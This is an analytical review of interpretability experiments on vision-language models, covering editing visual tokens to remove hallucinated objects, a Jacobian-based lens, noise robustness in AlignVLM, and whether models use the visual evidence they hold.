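With α = 1, the edit removes the part of k that points along t and leaves the rest unchanged. But Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the largest effect, which were 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA. The edit multiplies the dot product of k and t by (1 − α), so with LLaVA it reverses the component and makes it two and a half times as large. If k = (4, 3) and t = (1, 0), removing the component would give (0, 3), while LLaVA's setting gives (−10, 3). This pushes k strongly away from the word, and the result could be unlike any visual token the model normally processes.

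Jiang and colleagues used human annotations to decide which objects in the models' captions were invented, then edited out invented and correct objects separately.

| Result | InstructBLIP | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented objects removed, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Correct objects removed, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Invented objects removed, all together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Correct objects removed, all together | 15.0% | 8.3% |
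| Captions with an invented object, no edit | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| Captions with an invented object, after removing the invented ones | 33.2% | 35.5% |
| Captions with an invented object, after removing the correct ones | 58.3% | 52.4% |

The side effects on captions were small. The number of correctly mentioned objects rose slightly when they removed the invented ones. They suggest this is because the model fills the gap with objects it is more confident in. In one example, the original caption mentioned chairs and a parked car at a picnic, and the edited caption dropped both but added "several backpacks". After the edit, about a third of the captions still contained an invented object.

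In practice, new images don't come with annotations. When Jiang and colleagues used their detection method to choose what to remove, hallucinations fell by up to 25.7%. With annotations, they had reported reductions of 41.3% for InstructBLIP and 23.3% for LLaVA.

They say invented objects are easier to remove than correct ones because their presence in the visual tokens is weaker, which fits the lower confidence scores. But the model may also be only slightly more likely to mention an invented object than to leave it out, in which case any equally large change to the visual tokens might remove it from the caption. Pushing the tokens equally far along an unrelated word's vector would provide a baseline. If pushing them away from "giraffe" also removed the chairs from the caption, the success with "chair" would mean much less.

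The low figures for correct objects are more informative about readings. The model usually still named an object after every visual token was pushed away from that object's vector, so it doesn't depend on that one direction. For LLaVA, the edit at layer 19 may have come after some of the information had moved to text positions. That can't explain InstructBLIP, which was edited at layer 1 and still named about 84% of the correct objects. More likely, the visual tokens contain much other evidence for the object, such as its parts, texture and usual surroundings.

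The reading and the edit also use different vectors for the same word. The logit lens scores a visual token against the word's column in the unembedding matrix, while ProjectAway subtracts a hidden state taken from a sentence position. These vectors could point in quite different directions, so strictly speaking the experiment tests whether the model uses the hidden state's direction, not the unembedding direction used in the reading.

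### A lens built from effects

The Jacobian lens narrows the gap between a reading and its effect. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which give the change in each output number for a tiny change in each input number. To build the lens, a researcher calculates how small changes to the hidden states at layer l change the model's final states, and averages the derivatives over many inputs. With J_l for the resulting matrix, the reading is

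p_l = softmax(h_l J_l U).

The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity. For visual tokens, the derivatives should cover the final states at later positions, since only these can produce words of the answer. The hidden state then tends to make highly ranked words more likely at those positions.

This is still a prediction, because the derivatives describe small changes and the average may be wrong for a particular image or question. A researcher could test it by swapping the components of two words, for example "dog" and "cat", in the visual tokens of a photograph of a dog. A swap is a stronger test than a deletion because almost any damage can make "dog" disappear from a caption, but damage alone would rarely make the model describe a cat with the dog's spots.

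### Adding noise before ALIGN

The noise test on AlignVLM is also an intervention, though it changes the vision encoder's features rather than a particular word. ALIGN's score fell by 1.67 points, compared with 25.54 for the MLP. Masry and colleagues take this as support for their idea that keeping visual tokens inside the convex hull makes the model less sensitive to noise.

The noise also moved ALIGN's visual tokens very little, but that is weak evidence, since they may all lie close together anyway. Their closeness can't explain ALIGN's small loss in score. Suppose two patches produce visual tokens 10 units apart, and noise moves each by 2. Shrinking everything by a factor of 20 leaves them 0.5 apart, with noise of 0.1. The noise is still a fifth of the distance between the tokens, so the language model should find the patches just as hard to tell apart. So either the connector suppresses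 noise more than it suppresses the differences between patches, or the noise moves the tokens in directions that the language model ignores.

The hull constraint could be responsible, but the ALIGN and MLP models also have different encoders, because Masry and colleagues trained the vision encoder together with the connector in the first two stages. They added noise of the same size to both models' features. If the ALIGN model's encoder had learned to produce larger features, the noise would be weaker relative to them. Reporting the spread of each encoder's features, or scaling the noise to match it, would settle this. It would also help to know whether they normalised the features before adding the noise.

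None of this tests whether AlignVLM uses the words in its distributions. The connector would make that test unusually easy, because the weights are part of the model's calculation. A researcher could move the weight that white patches assign to commas onto an unrelated word and check whether the answers change. The closest published experiment removed all but 3,400 tokens, which shows that the model can do without the removed tokens but doesn't show how it uses the remaining ones.

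### Errors with the evidence present

Veikherman and colleagues asked how often a model gives a wrong answer even though its visual tokens contain the right one. Their multiple-choice questions are about an object's colour, material or shape, for example "What is the color of the traffic light?" They call an error a utilization failure if the tokens contained the evidence and a representation failure if they didn't.

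Researchers cannot directly observe whether the evidence is present, so they use trained classifiers to test for both the object and the correct attribute. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA 1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's were utilization failures, meaning the evidence was present but the model did not use it.

A classifier can be wrong, and they derive a lower bound to allow for that. Let a be the share of errors in which the classifier finds no evidence, and b the same share after adding noise to the object in the image. The bound is

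share of utilization failures ≥ 1 − a / b.

For LLaVA, a is 15.6% and the published bound is 77.5%, so b is about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The reasoning is that moderate noise only weakens the evidence, so a classifier that misses the evidence 69% of the time after noise should miss it at least that often when it is absent.

That assumption could fail. Suppose a model has recognised a fire engine but has no information about its colour. A classifier could still detect "red", because the word is associated with fire engines. Noise over the object hides the fire engine as well as the colour, so it would remove this clue and make b too high. The problem may be limited in practice, since a model that could guess the usual colour would often answer correctly and wouldn't appear among the errors.

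Some apparent utilization failures may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's detailed descriptions into a few options, so that "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" count as triangular, "off white" as gray, and "beige" as white. A model that calls an octagonal sign "square" gets the question wrong. The classifier, which was trained on the merged labels, may still detect evidence for "triangular" in the same visual tokens. The error would then count as a utilization failure, although the model had only not been told how the dataset defines its shapes. Checking a sample of the errors by hand would show how common such cases are.

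They then tried to make the models use the evidence. At every layer, they raised the attention scores from the question to the object's region by 2, which multiplies the region's weight relative to other positions by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifier had found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.74% of previously correct answers wrong.

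The twofold difference supports the distinction, since the intervention was the same in both groups. The classifier's output evidently predicts something about whether the visual tokens can help. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence stayed wrong, so either low attention to the object wasn't the main problem or the classifier had detected information that the model can't use to answer. In the group without evidence, the classifier may have missed the evidence in some of the 12% of errors that were corrected. Others may have been corrected by luck, because disturbing the model can switch its answer to another of the five shapes, which will sometimes be the right one. Raising attention to a random region of the same size would show how often luck alone corrects an error.
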